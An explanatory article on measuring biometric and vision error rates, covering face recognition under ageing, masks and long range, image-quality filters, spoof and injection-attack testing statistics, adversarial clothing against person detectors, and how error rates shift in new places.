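Grother and colleagues attributed most of the remaining errors on good portraits to ageing, facial injury and poor image quality. To measure ageing, they enrolled the earliest mugshot of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million photos taken up to 18 years later. With algorithms set to allow one false positive per hundred searches, misses rose steadily with the time between photos. Ageing by up to 18 years added considerably more misses than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people did. However, the most accurate algorithms made fewer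 errors after 18 years than mid-ranking ones made after four.

A better camera can't fix ageing, because the old photo is the problem. Operators can only replace the photo on a schedule, as passport offices do. NIST's 2025 slides list gaps of more than 20 years between photos and the ageing of children among the subjects it planned to test next. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* that NIST also planned to switch its search tests to new collections on 30 November 2026, with more cameras, more varied image quality and longer time gaps. If miss rates jump between the autumn and winter tables, the cause may be harder pictures and not the software.

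Poor images cause misses mostly when the match threshold is strict. In 2019, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, at least 5 percent of images gave scores too low to clearly separate true matches from false ones. A detective reading a ranked list may never notice the low scores, but an automatic system rejects everything below its threshold, which has to be set higher to avoid falsely matching twins and lookalikes.

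Idemia's algorithm missed 1.11 percent of people in a gallery of 12 million mugshots when NIST allowed one false positive per thousand searches. The article also gives a miss rate of 0.05 percent for a gallery of the same size. If that figure refers to NIST's usual limit of three per thousand, tightening the limit to one made misses about 22 times as common. In its slides, NIST describes the error curve as hitting "a wall" at this point and suggests twins as a possible reason. If so, a miss can result from a poor photo combined with a lookalike elsewhere in the gallery, and the operator can only do something about the photo.

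### Faces behind masks

In 2020 most airport passengers wore masks, but NIST had no large collection of masked photos, so Mei Ngan and colleagues at NIST drew masks on unmasked photos. Software located the chin, nose and cheeks in each border photo and filled in a mask-shaped area with solid colour. The masks varied in shape (wide or round), colour (black or light blue) and how much of the nose they covered. The team compared the masked photos with unmasked application photos, using about six million pictures of a million people and thresholds that gave one false match per 100,000 comparisons.

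All 89 algorithms in that first test predated the pandemic. The best rejected about 0.3 percent of genuine pairs without masks and about 5 percent with them. Many otherwise competent algorithms rejected between 20 and 50 percent of masked pairs. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors, and black masks caused more than blue ones. False matches stayed level or fell slightly, as they generally do when a single picture is poor.

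Developers then trained their software on masked faces. By the end of November 2020 NIST had results for 152 algorithms, and some developers had cut their errors on masked faces by a factor of up to ten. The best algorithms failed to match between 2.4 and 5 percent of pairs of images of the same person, roughly the same error rate as the leading software of 2017 had on uncovered faces. The lowest of these rates was still eight times what the best algorithms had achieved without masks a few months earlier.

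The second study also tested pairs of photos in which both people wore masks. For most algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common as when the stored photo was unmasked. A defect shared by both pictures can raise their similarity score, and two strangers in the same blue mask share much of what the camera sees. Letting people enrol in masks to reduce later rejections therefore makes it easier for impostors to be accepted.

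Masks drawn onto photos leave out many effects of real ones. Every drawn mask fits the face exactly, in one flat colour, on a photo of an uncovered face. Real masks slip, crease, catch the light, carry patterns and fog people's glasses, and a camera may fail to find the face at all. In autumn 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested complete systems, cameras included, with 582 volunteers who wore their own masks and were not trying to hide. The median system identified about 93 percent of people without masks and 77 percent with them, while the best fell only from about 100 percent to 96. DHS measured identification by whole systems and NIST measured single comparisons, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But the median loss of 16 points suggests that drawn masks did not exaggerate the problem.

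Fingerprint and iris systems lose accuracy in a similar way when part of the trait is missing. Biometric Update's *NIST relaunches 1 to N fingerprint biometrics matching evaluations* gives one vendor's results in NIST's fingerprint tests. Searches with the four fingers of the left hand missed 1.60 percent of people, compared with 1.20 percent for the right hand and 0.22 percent for both. If the two hands failed independently and one good hand were enough, searches with both would miss about 0.02 percent. The measured rate is eleven times that, so people whose left hand gives poor prints are probably more likely than others to have a difficult right hand too.

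Searching with one iris instead of two raises the miss rate, especially at strict thresholds. In May 2026 NIST results for one algorithm and a gallery of 500,000 people, the miss rate at one false positive per hundred searches was 0.51 percent with both eyes and 1.2 percent with one. At one false positive per thousand, it rose to only 0.61 percent with both eyes but to 11.3 percent with one. A single iris may therefore be enough for access to an office but not for an unattended search of a national database.

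### Long range and steep angles

At a few hundred metres, the first problem is that a face covers too few pixels. An ordinary camera that spreads 1,920 pixels over a 52-degree view records a face 300 metres away as about one pixel wide. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) describes failures reported by Johns Hopkins University researchers on faces smaller than about 8 by 8 pixels. Recording a face 8 pixels wide takes a lens with about eight times the magnification at 300 metres and about 25 times at a kilometre.

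Air also distorts images of distant faces. Pockets of warmer and cooler air bend light by different amounts and change from moment to moment, so a distant face ripples and blurs, and a longer lens enlarges the ripples along with the face. A camera on a mast or drone also looks down on people, so it records more of the hair and forehead and less of the eyes and mouth than a passport photo does. Video helps somewhat, because in a few frames the air may be steady and the person may look up.

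The main research effort on this problem is BRIAR (Biometric Recognition and Identification at Altitude and Range), a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA. It aims to recognise people at up to 1,000 metres and from steep angles. David Cornett and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported in 2023 that they had recorded about 1,000 people for the programme in more than 350,000 still images and 1,300 hours of video, using surveillance cameras, specialised long-range cameras and drones. Because the face may be too small or hidden, BRIAR systems also use body shape and gait (the way someone walks). Both remain visible in smaller images than face recognition needs, but a long coat hides body shape and a heavy bag changes gait.

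FarSight, a system that Feng Liu and colleagues reported on in 2025, recognizes people by combining face, gait and body shape. It tracks people in video, repairs the images, extracts features from each of the three traits and gives more weight to whichever is clearest. In one-to-one checks with a false accept rate of 0.1 percent, it accepted 34.1 percentage points more genuine pairs than the team's previous version. In searches, the right person was among the top 20 candidates 17.8 percent more often. In searches that could include people outside the gallery, it made 34.3 percent fewer errors at a false positive rate of 1 percent. These gains come from all the changes together, so they don't show how much gait or body shape contributed.

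A gain of 34.1 points means that the previous version rejected at least 34 percent of genuine pairs. It did so at a false match rate (FMR) of one in a thousand, which is a thousand times more lenient than the one in a million that NIST uses for border photos. An FMR of one in a million would be hard to measure with BRIAR's data. A thousand people form 499,500 pairs, so by the rule of 3, even a test with no false matches would show only that the FMR is below about six in a million, and that assumes the pairs are independent.

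NIST has begun to test developers' software under these conditions. Its *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* covers outdoor video at 300 metres and more, with directional light and possible turbulence. The software must identify people who are in the gallery and ignore those who aren't. Liu and colleagues, who entered FarSight in the evaluation, say the 2025 evaluation used BRIAR data.

### Scoring images and refusing the worst

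An operator who knows that a picture is poor can take another. Image quality software automates that judgement by giving each picture a score that should predict whether matching will fail. If the software rejects a usable picture, the person has to pose again unnecessarily, and if it accepts a bad one, matching fails later.

NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* sets the thresholds of 15 accurate face verifiers so that 1 percent of genuine pairs fail to match (the false non-match rate, or FNMR). It then discards the pictures with the lowest quality scores and recomputes the FNMR. The error-versus-discard curve plots the FNMR against the share of pictures discarded. With perfect quality scores, the curve would drop to zero once the worst 1 percent of pictures were discarded, while with random scores it would stay flat.

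In an early round of a NIST test of image quality assessment, the best software cut the false non-match rate (FNMR) from 1 percent to 0.59 percent by discarding the 1 percent of images it rated worst, according to Biometric Update's *Rank One stands out in NIST test of image quality assessment*. For example, suppose 1,000 of 100,000 genuine pairs fail to match. After 1,000 discards, 99,000 pairs remain, and about 584 of them fail. The software has therefore removed about 416 failures, along with about 584 pictures that would have matched.

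Discarding more pictures lowers the FNMR but inconveniences users more. The invented figures below are for 10,000 honest travellers at a gate that rejects the 5 percent of pictures with the lowest scores.

| | No filter | Worst 5% refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refused for a poor picture | 0 | 500 |
| Compared | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Wrongly rejected by the matcher | 100 | 40 |
| FNMR | 1.00% | 0.42% |
| Turned away in all | 100 (1.0%) | 540 (5.4%) |

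The filter more than halves the FNMR, but it also turns away more than five times as many people. Allowing a second photo lowers that number, though it stays higher than it would be without the filter. If 300 of the 500 refused travellers take a good picture on the second try, about 240 people still end up at the officer's desk. Without the filter, the gate could offer a second try only to the 100 people it rejected. At the same success rate, 40 would go to the desk, although impostors would also get a second try.

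The trade-off is different at enrolment, because a bad reference photo affects every later check that uses it. Suppose the same filter runs in a passport office, where retaking 500 photos prevents 60 bad ones. If each of those 60 would have failed at 20 later border checks, the 500 retakes prevent 1,200 rejections.

UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, scored 32 million enrolment photos with OFIQ, an open-source quality tool that accompanies the international standard, as Biometric Update's *Face biometric image quality tool evolves with next ISO standard* reports. It then used two million pairs of photos, each pair showing the same person, to choose a cut-off score of 25. Of its active photos, 23.7 percent fall below that, but roughly 90 percent of those still work for face recognition. Applying the cut-off to existing photos would therefore reject about 21 percent of them needlessly to catch about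 2.4 percent that are unusable. UNHCR will apply it only to new photos, where a retake takes about a minute. Quality scores had only a "weak to moderate" correlation with match scores, but they were still the best predictor UNHCR had, ahead of the age of the photo.

DHS researchers were more critical of OFIQ. They tested it with 16 commercial face recognition systems and found that the filter "did not substantially reduce error rates", according to Biometric Update's *DHS study suggests OFIQ value ‘extremely limited’ for its biometrics use cases*. The systems accurately matched faces that OFIQ had scored as very poor, and in some cases retaking the picture brought no real improvement. However, the researchers saw a use for OFIQ in picking the best of several pictures. Christoph Busch, who works on the standard, replied that the size of the DHS dataset and the choice of systems made the result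 less relevant to OFIQ's purpose, and that OFIQ performs best on NIST's error-versus-discard curves, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics image quality assessment tool maturing as eu-LISA plans integration*.

Both findings can be right, because NIST sets the threshold so that 1 percent of genuine pairs fail, which guarantees that there are failures to remove. At a realistic setting, today's best algorithms reject only 0.14 percent of genuine visa and border pairs, or 14 of every 10,000 travellers. A filter that refused 500 of the 10,000 and caught 60 percent of the failures, as in the example above, would prevent eight rejections but needlessly refuse 492 people. The more accurate the matcher, the fewer failures a quality filter can prevent. A filter can still prevent many at kiosks, where nearly 4 percent of genuine pairs fail, and there NIST discards the worst 20 percent of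 pictures instead of 1 or 5 percent.

A quality score also can't fully predict whether two photos will match, because the software computes it from only one of them. It can't be used to detect that the stored photo is 15 years old or labelled with the wrong name.

A photographer can't tell from a single score what to fix. The ISO/IEC 29794-5 standard therefore includes 27 measures of particular features as well as an overall score, according to Biometric Update's *Consultation now open for ISO face biometric data quality standard* (2026). NIST tests software that measures such defects. To know the right answer for each picture, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, placed cameras at known angles to people's heads, measured features such as the distance between the eyes by hand, and added known amounts of blur or wrong exposure to good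 pictures. All the software had some success, but the amount of evidence varies greatly between defects, with 12,000 pictures for sideways tilt of the head, 6,000 for motion blur and only 30 for covered faces.

Measurements made by hand contain errors, so no software can score perfectly on them, and even the camera angles can be wrong. In an updated edition of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2024) corrected one set of head angles by 10 degrees after finding a systematic offset. They also replaced the median error with the mean and added a penalty for failing to find a face. Previously, software could fail completely on some pictures with little effect on its median error.

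Rejecting poor images matters most in police searches, where an investigator may submit any image and the software can return a ranked list even if the scores are weak. Police in the US arrested Christopher Gatlin without corroborating evidence after a search with a grainy photo of a hooded, partly hidden face, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The photo couldn't reasonably have led to a reliable identification, and a minimum quality rule for search images might have prevented the search.

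## How are spoofing and deliberate evasion tested?

Testers can't measure how often spoofs fool a face verifier by counting failures in ordinary photos, as they can for bad light, because an attacker chooses the artefact and the moment and tries again after a failure. The result therefore depends on which artefacts the laboratory built and how well its staff used them. The international standard for these tests, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), warns that two laboratories may get different error rates from the same product.

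Attackers also have different goals. An impostor wants the system to recognise them as someone else, while a concealer wants to avoid recognition, as a person on a watchlist might. According to the standard's Czech edition, *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), in the database Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh, both need an artefact that passes for a natural face or finger. The impostor's artefact must also match the victim's record, whereas the concealer's should not match any record.

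### The error rates of a spoof test

The standard sorts artefacts into species, meaning artefacts that share a production method. Masks of ten different people belong to one species if the laboratory made them all the same way. For each species, the tester computes the attack presentation classification error rate:

APCER = attacks of that species classed as honest / all attacks of that species

The bona fide presentation classification error rate covers the opposite mistake:

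BPCER = honest presentations classed as attacks / all honest presentations

If a laboratory shows a phone 200 printed photos and the attack detector accepts six as genuine, the APCER for printed photos is 3 percent. Sometimes the system doesn't respond at all. This stops an attacker but also turns away a legitimate user, so testers have to define a non-response beforehand and report how often it happens.

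APCER covers only the attack detector, so for the complete system testers measure the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), the share of attacks with one species that the system accepts. Suppose a kind of mask gets past the attack detector in 20 of 100 attempts, and the matcher then accepts eight of those 20. The APCER is 20 percent and the IAPAR is 8 percent. Testers can't calculate the IAPAR by multiplying separately measured error rates, because the masks that fool the detector may also be the ones that look most like the victim.

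A vendor can reduce the IAPAR to zero by setting a very strict match threshold. In one illustration in the Czech edition, the system accepts no attacks but rejects 65 percent of honest users. In another, it rejects only 1 percent of honest users but accepts 41 percent of attacks. The 2023 edition therefore added a measure that sums the two rates, which is 65 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second. In a third illustration, a better threshold accepts 3 percent of attacks and rejects 4 percent of honest users, for a sum of 7 percent. The sum gives equal weight to accepted attacks and rejected customers, which few banks would agree with, so a buyer still needs both rates. The standard does, however, forbid testers to merge APCER and BPCER into one score.

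### Why the worst attack type counts

Testers can average an error rate over honest users because honest users come in a natural mix. Attackers don't. In this invented test, a system stops every printed photo and hardly any masks:

| Attack type | Attempts | Classed as honest | APCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo | 950 | 0 | 0% |
| Mask | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Both together | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

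The system accepts four out of five mask attacks, even though it accepts only 4 percent of attacks on average. The average also depends on how many attempts of each type the laboratory's budget allows. With 500 attempts of each type, the same system would have averaged 40 percent.

An example in the ISO/IEC standard compares two systems tested against ten species, or types, of attack instrument. The first stops every attack from nine species and none from the tenth, so it stops 90 percent overall. The second stops 85 percent of attacks from each species. By the standard's reasoning, the first system is less secure, because attackers who discover the tenth species can get in every time. The first system becomes the better choice if something else keeps that species out. For example, an officer at a border gate might notice a mask, but nobody is watching a cash machine.

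For this reason the standard recommends judging a system by its APCER for the most successful species within a given attacker's means. Attackers who know less than the laboratory, or who choose whatever is easiest to make, will have a lower success rate than this, but those with a species that the laboratory never tried may have a higher one.

The worst-case figure can overstate the true error rate when each species is tested only a few times. Suppose a system's true APCER is 2 percent for each of ten species, and the laboratory makes 20 attempts with each. There is a 98 percent chance of at least one success in the 200 attempts, and a single success in 20 gives that species a measured rate of 5 percent. The reported worst case will therefore nearly always be at least 2.5 times the true rate. A laboratory can reduce this bias by running a second, larger round on the species that succeeded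 in the first.

Formal security evaluations are even stricter. If the evaluator can build one artefact that gets through repeatedly (a "golden fake" in the standard), the product fails regardless of its other results.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), the largest public test of this kind, evaluated 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 attack images and 21,000 genuine ones. The algorithms were passive, meaning they analysed ordinary colour pictures without requiring the user to do anything. All 82 had a function for detecting impersonation, and 27 also had one for detecting evasion.

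NIST used nine categories of attack, all publicly documented, but named only those that several developers' algorithms could detect. The table gives the lowest APCER any algorithm achieved on some of the named categories, with thresholds set for a BPCER of 1 percent.

| Attack type | Impersonation | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed or replayed photo | 0% | 0.9% |
| The same, edges out of view | 0.5% | 6% |
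| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

Each column combines the results of several algorithms, so no single algorithm matched all the results in a column. Since even the best algorithm missed 13 percent of type 4, all 82 had a worst-type APCER of at least 13 percent at this setting. For the 27 that tried to detect evasion, the worst-type figure was at least 62 percent. A stricter threshold catches more attacks but flags many more honest users. To miss just 1 percent of the type 4 impersonation images, the best algorithm had to flag 20 percent of honest users.

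The two tasks used the same 619 images for type 4, so the gap between 13 and 62 percent comes from the software, not the attack. Ngan and colleagues suggest that developers designed the two functions for different attacks. A buyer who wants to catch people hiding from a watchlist therefore can't rely on results from an impersonation test.

Every algorithm made more errors on photos when the edges of the paper or tablet and the attacker's hands were out of view. Some algorithms probably relied partly on those edges. A test using only photos that were easy to recognise as photos would have overstated how well those algorithms judged the face itself.

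Video helped many of the algorithms, though NIST had only 79 attack videos for the impersonation task. Adding the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms gave better results than the best single algorithm in every impersonation category. The algorithms evidently miss different attacks, just as different sensors miss different pedestrians.

### The 2024 demonstration and the 2025 rally

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests complete products with live users at the Maryland Test Facility. It tests both passive systems and active ones, which ask the user to do something, such as turn their head.

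In the 2024 DHS demonstration, the active systems wrongly flagged between 3.5 and 58.6 percent of honest users, and none met the benchmark, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. They did better against attacks, with ten of 12 system combinations meeting the threshold for the simplest class and six meeting it for the two harder classes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. One system had an error rate of 88 percent on screens and printouts, compared with a median of 2 percent.

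DHS published the results of its next test, the 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, in 2026. The test involved 645 volunteers, three phone models and three classes of attack, according to the face recognition company Paravision (2026). Class A attacks are cheap ones such as printouts and screens, class B attacks are moderate ones such as masks, and class C attacks need special equipment or more money.

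*RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, from Biometric Update, reports that two of 18 systems met the thresholds for both BPCER and APCER. Of the six active systems, two met the BPCER threshold and three met or beat the APCER threshold. Of the 12 passive systems, eight met the BPCER threshold but only one met the APCER threshold. The table shows the two systems that met both thresholds and the only system that stopped every attack.

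| System | Type | APCER | BPCER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | under 0.5% |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | 6% |

Identy.io exceeded the 5 percent limit on BPCER, the rate at which a system wrongly rejects genuine users as spoofs, by one percentage point. Paravision's system took 2.3 seconds and Idemia's took 23, but asking users to do more didn't improve detection in this comparison. DHS did not name any of the systems in its results, so companies have had to identify themselves, and those with poor results have little reason to.

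The pass rate looks low partly because of how the rally reports APCER. According to Incode, whose passive system came second to Paravision's on this measure, the reported figure is the rate for the worst attack subtype in the worst class. Paravision put the runner-up's rate at about 13 percent, eight times its own. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* reports that one passive system blocked all the class C attacks but still missed the APCER threshold, so attacks that are more expensive to make aren't necessarily harder to detect.

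The two tests do not show that passive systems got worse between 2024 and 2025, because the facility's staff may have used better artefacts or become more skilled with them. According to ISO/IEC, such changes can greatly affect the error rate.

### What a 0 percent APCER proves

The rule of 3 applies to each species separately, so showing an APCER of 1 percent or less takes about 300 attempts per species with no successes. Twenty attempts with no successes are compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent.

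*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) reports zero accepted attacks across three attack classes and two phone operating systems. The strength of that result depends on the number of attempts per subtype. The leading passive and active rates of 1.7 and 3.3 percent, and the passive runner-up's 13 percent, match one, two and eight successes in 60 attempts, but other totals also fit, so 60 is only a guess. If 60 is right, Identy.io's true rate on a given subtype could be as high as 4.9 percent and Idemia's as high as about 10 percent, so the test would be too small to show which of the two stops more attacks.

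Attempts with the same artefact aren't independent either. In NIST's test, the best algorithm missed none of 207 images of silicone masks. If the images were independent, the rule of 3 would put its miss rate at no more than 1.4 percent. But if they showed only ten masks, and each mask either always or never fooled the algorithm, the upper limit would be 26 percent of such masks.

*Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) points out that remote attackers can also practise, since they can attack an online identity check repeatedly, in private and at little cost. At an APCER of 1.7 percent, 40 independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success, and an attacker who learns from each failure should do better. Limiting attempts may therefore improve security as much as a better detector would, but the APCER doesn't reflect the effect of a limit.

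### Liveness checks and honest users

BPCER has the opposite problem, because almost everyone who uses an identity check is honest. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applicants are attackers and the system performs like Idemia's in the rally. It would stop about 97 attackers and flag about 4,800 honest people, or roughly 49 for each attacker it catches. The share of attackers is hypothetical, and the ratio would be even worse for a bank with a smaller share.

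The rally's 5 percent limit is also lenient compared with the error rate of the best matchers at borders, which reject 0.14 percent of genuine pairs. Selfies are harder to match than border photos, but at these rates the liveness check will probably turn away many more honest applicants than the matcher will.

BPCER also depends on the light and the phone. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive systems, each set by its vendor for a BPCER of 1 percent, on genuine selfies from 634 volunteers. The rate stayed below 3 percent on all three phones tested for seven systems in office light with staff guiding the volunteers, for four when an app took the picture automatically, and for one in near darkness.

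One system flagged nobody in office light, but in the dark it flagged 66 percent of volunteers on an iPhone 14 and 4 percent on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A test on only one phone could have made the system look unusable or nearly acceptable, depending on the phone.

The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether darkness helps attackers directly, but darkness may help them indirectly. Howard and colleagues warn that owners of fragile systems will feel pressure to loosen the threshold until honest users stop complaining. The looser threshold then also applies in good light, where a stricter one would have worked. If a vendor reports APCER at one setting and sells the product at another, the reported figure doesn't measure the security of the product as sold.

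### Attacks withheld from training

Developers train attack detectors on examples of attacks, and a detector can learn what those examples look like without learning what makes a face genuine. To check for this, testers leave one type of attack out of the training data. For example, they train the detector on printed photos and screens, then test it only on masks. They repeat this for each type and report the results separately. If the error rate on masks is 2 percent with masks in the training data and 45 percent without them, the 2 percent figure applies only to masks like those the developer had.

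This design needs control over training, which is possible with academic datasets. According to Howard and colleagues, the face dataset SiW came with such protocols in 2018. Testers of commercial products don't control the training data, so they have to keep their attacks secret. Ngan and colleagues withheld the names of NIST's attack types partly to discourage developers from tuning their software to those attacks. Every type was publicly documented, so some developers had probably already trained on similar attacks. The test was harder than a public benchmark, but it didn't test truly new attacks.

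Withheld attack types give weak statistical evidence even when there are thousands of images of each, because the sample size is the number of types. A detector that stops five out of five withheld types could still miss up to 45 percent of new types, at 95 percent confidence. This bound assumes that new types resemble a random draw from the same pool, but attackers look for types the detector misses.

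Testing every type of spoof isn't possible. For fingerprints alone, ISO/IEC says that tens of thousands of types could easily be defined with current materials. Proper statistics would require hundreds of thousands of presentations, and the results still wouldn't carry over to the next new material. The standard therefore treats a test as giving no information about attacks it didn't include. This is stricter than necessary, because a detector that stops nine varied types is more likely to stop a tenth than a detector that stops only two. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the error rate for an untested type from such results.

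Results also go out of date as developers respond to them. Incode says it retrained its models after the rally and, within two or three months, passed the hardest level of another laboratory's spoof test with no errors of either kind. Its software may have improved, the other laboratory's attacks may have been easier for it to detect, or both. To distinguish between these explanations, a tester would have to repeat the rally's attacks on the new version.

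### Injected video

All the tests described so far put something in front of a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds recorded or synthetic video straight into the software. Ngan and colleagues note that software may be unable to tell a virtual camera from the physical one on a personal device. NIST left injection out of its evaluation, and the ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device.

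An APCER measured with masks and screens is therefore weak evidence of how well a system detects injected video. Passive detectors often rely on traces of a second capture, such as paper texture or the glow of a display, which injected video lacks, so a detector that catches every mask and screen may still accept an injected video.

Deepfakes, which are synthetic videos of a real person, can be shown to the camera (a presentation attack) or fed into the system in place of the camera's video (an injection attack). The FIDO Alliance added deepfake videos to its presentation attack tests in 2023, but those tests show the video on a screen in front of a phone. A product can pass them and still fail when the same video is injected.

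The European standards body CEN published a separate specification for injection tests, CEN/TS 18099, in 2024. It distinguishes the method, which is the route by which false data enters the system, from the instrument, which is the false data itself. Checks on the device and the app defend against the method, while analysis of the video defends against the instrument. A laboratory with three routes and four kinds of false data has 12 combinations to test, and a system that stops 11 of them is still vulnerable to the twelfth.

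In an injection test, software can replay one video a thousand times, but the system will probably give nearly the same answer each time, so the replays are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Useful variety comes from different identities, content and devices. The test also needs honest users with unusual equipment, such as an external webcam, because a check that treats every unfamiliar camera as an attack will lock them out. An update to the phone's operating system can change the result even if the product hasn't changed, so injection test results go out of date sooner than results from tests with masks.

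### Printed patterns against person detectors

Researchers have used optimisation software to design patterns for deliberately evading person detectors. Wearing or carrying one lowers the detector's score for that person, so it misses them even in plain view. Two cars similarly missed the dummy in reflective strips, but those strips were not designed to fool a car.

Evaluation usually begins with a digital test. Software adds the evasion pattern to people in stored images, and the tester compares the miss rate before and after. This is cheap, and every detector is tested on identical images. In a physical test, a camera films people wearing the printed pattern, and the colours, folds, angle and light vary.

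*Adversarial T-shirt!* (2020), by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, reports a pattern that defeated the detector YOLOv2 in 74 percent of digital trials and 57 percent of physical ones. The best earlier method succeeded in 18 percent of physical trials. Digital results therefore overstated the threat, but by less than the earlier work had suggested. YOLOv2 was already old by then, and these figures can't be carried over to current detectors.

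A physical test of a pattern needs a control, because any large object on a person's chest hides part of their body and may cause some misses by itself. The same people have to walk the same route with an ordinary print of the same size. The success rate also depends on who is counted. Some testers count only people whom the detector found without the pattern. If a detector misses 10 percent of people in plain clothes and the pattern hides 57 percent of the rest, these testers report a success rate of 57 percent, but the total miss rate is 61 percent.

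A trial with few wearers gives an imprecise result, however many images it produces. If ten people take part and the detector either misses or finds each of them for most of the video, a measured rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 30 points either way, which is wider than the 17-point gap between the digital and physical results above. About 100 wearers would reduce the margin to ten points.

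A per-image rate also doesn't show whether the person escapes notice, because that depends on how long the detector misses them without a break. If a pattern worked from one angle but not another, the misses would cluster, and the detector could fail to detect the person for seconds at a time.

Testers should also report results for patterns separately, as they do for masks and photos. Patterns designed to fool one detector tend to work less well on others, so a system may resist a published set only because it differs from the detector the patterns were designed against. In a fairer test, specialists design new patterns against the system itself, and testers measure the result on the whole vehicle. Ordinary ink changes what a camera records but has little effect on radar, so a car that uses both may still brake for someone its camera has missed.

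## Does a measured error rate hold in a new place or population?

An error rate describes a system in the conditions where testers measured it. A border agency may buy a face verifier that a laboratory tested on office workers, and a carmaker may test a person detector in California and then sell the car in Norway. The software is the same, but its error rate may change. How much it changes depends on what else is different.

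### Three ways for use to differ from the test

The mildest change is a new mix of familiar conditions. For example, a detector tested mostly by day may be used in a city with long winter nights. Its error rate in the dark is the same as it was in the test, but more of its encounters now happen in the dark, so its overall error rate can differ from the measured one.

Inputs unlike any in the test are a harder problem. For example, a person detector may be used where people carry loads on their heads. If the test included no such people, its results can't be used to calculate an error rate for them.

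The correct label for an image can also change while the image stays the same. Before 2020, an attack detector could reasonably flag a covered nose and mouth as an attempt to avoid recognition, but within months of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, most honest travellers were wearing masks. For person detectors, the correct label depends on the annotation rules. If one city's annotators label a cyclist as a person and another's don't, the same detector can have different miss rates on near-identical streets.

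### Working out a new mix

When a new place differs only in how often each condition occurs, its error rate is the average of the rates for each condition, weighted by how often that condition occurs there. If a detector misses 0.5 percent of people on clear days, 2 percent at night and 20 percent in fog, its overall miss rate will be higher in a place where fog replaces some of the clear days.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test | Adds | Share in new city | Adds |
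|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.5% | 90% | 0.45 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Night | 2% | 9% | 0.18 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Fog | 20% | 1% | 0.20 | 10% | 2.00 |
| Overall | | 100% | **0.83%** | 100% | **3.05%** |

The overall miss rate nearly quadruples although the detector is no worse in any condition. This calculation, called reweighting, needs no new tests, but it requires a separate miss rate for each condition, the local mix of conditions, and the assumption that each rate holds in the new place. That assumption may fail if "night" covers both lit high streets and country roads, which are effectively two conditions.

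Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty from conditions that were rarely tested. If the testers ran 10,000 independent encounters, only 100 were in fog, so the 20 percent figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. That margin barely affects the overall rate when fog makes up 1 percent of encounters, but it can shift the rate by 0.8 points when fog makes up 10 percent. The reweighted 3.05 percent is only about as precise as the result of a fresh test of 1,500 encounters in the new city.

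### Conditions nobody tested

Suppose a share u of encounters falls in conditions the testers never tried, and the system errs at rate e in the rest. The overall rate is

(1 − u) × e + u × (error rate in the untested conditions)

The last term is unknown and could be as high as 100 percent, so the overall rate can exceed e by almost u. If 1 percent of encounters happen in untested heavy snow, the 0.83 percent above could become 1.82 percent. That increase may be tolerable, but if the claimed rate is 1 in 10,000, even half a day of untested snow a year could push the error rate above it, because half a day is about 14 in 10,000 of the time.

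A more general bound covers every kind of change at once. The total variation distance between test and use is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The system makes an error" is such an event, so

error rate in use ≤ error rate in the test + total variation distance

For a list of conditions, the distance is half the sum of the differences in their shares. In the example this is (40 + 31 + 9) / 2, or 40 percentage points. The bound allows for every extra encounter at night or in fog ending in a miss, so it permits a miss rate of up to 40.83 percent. The true rate is 3.05 percent.

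The bound is correct but useless for a target error rate near 1 in 10,000, because it helps only if the distance is smaller than the target. The share of driving done after dark can change by more than that from one week to the next. Nobody could confirm so small a distance either, because detecting a difference of 1 in 10,000 in a feature that half of all inputs share takes more than 100 million samples from each place. For whole images the distance is usually close to its maximum of 1, since a different camera or street makes almost every picture recognisably different.

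### Pedestrian detectors in another city

The standard way to measure the effect of a new place is to train a detector on one dataset and test it on another. Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) did this in *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, using the Caltech videos from Los Angeles and CityPersons, which contains street images from 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table gives log-average miss rates on the "reasonable" subset.

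| Detector | Los Angeles, trained there | CityPersons, trained in Los Angeles | Los Angeles, trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 41.4% | 10.2% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 43.7% | 12.1% |
| ALFNet | 6.1% | 47.3% | 17.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 36.5% | 8.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 9.7% | 40.8% | 11.8% |

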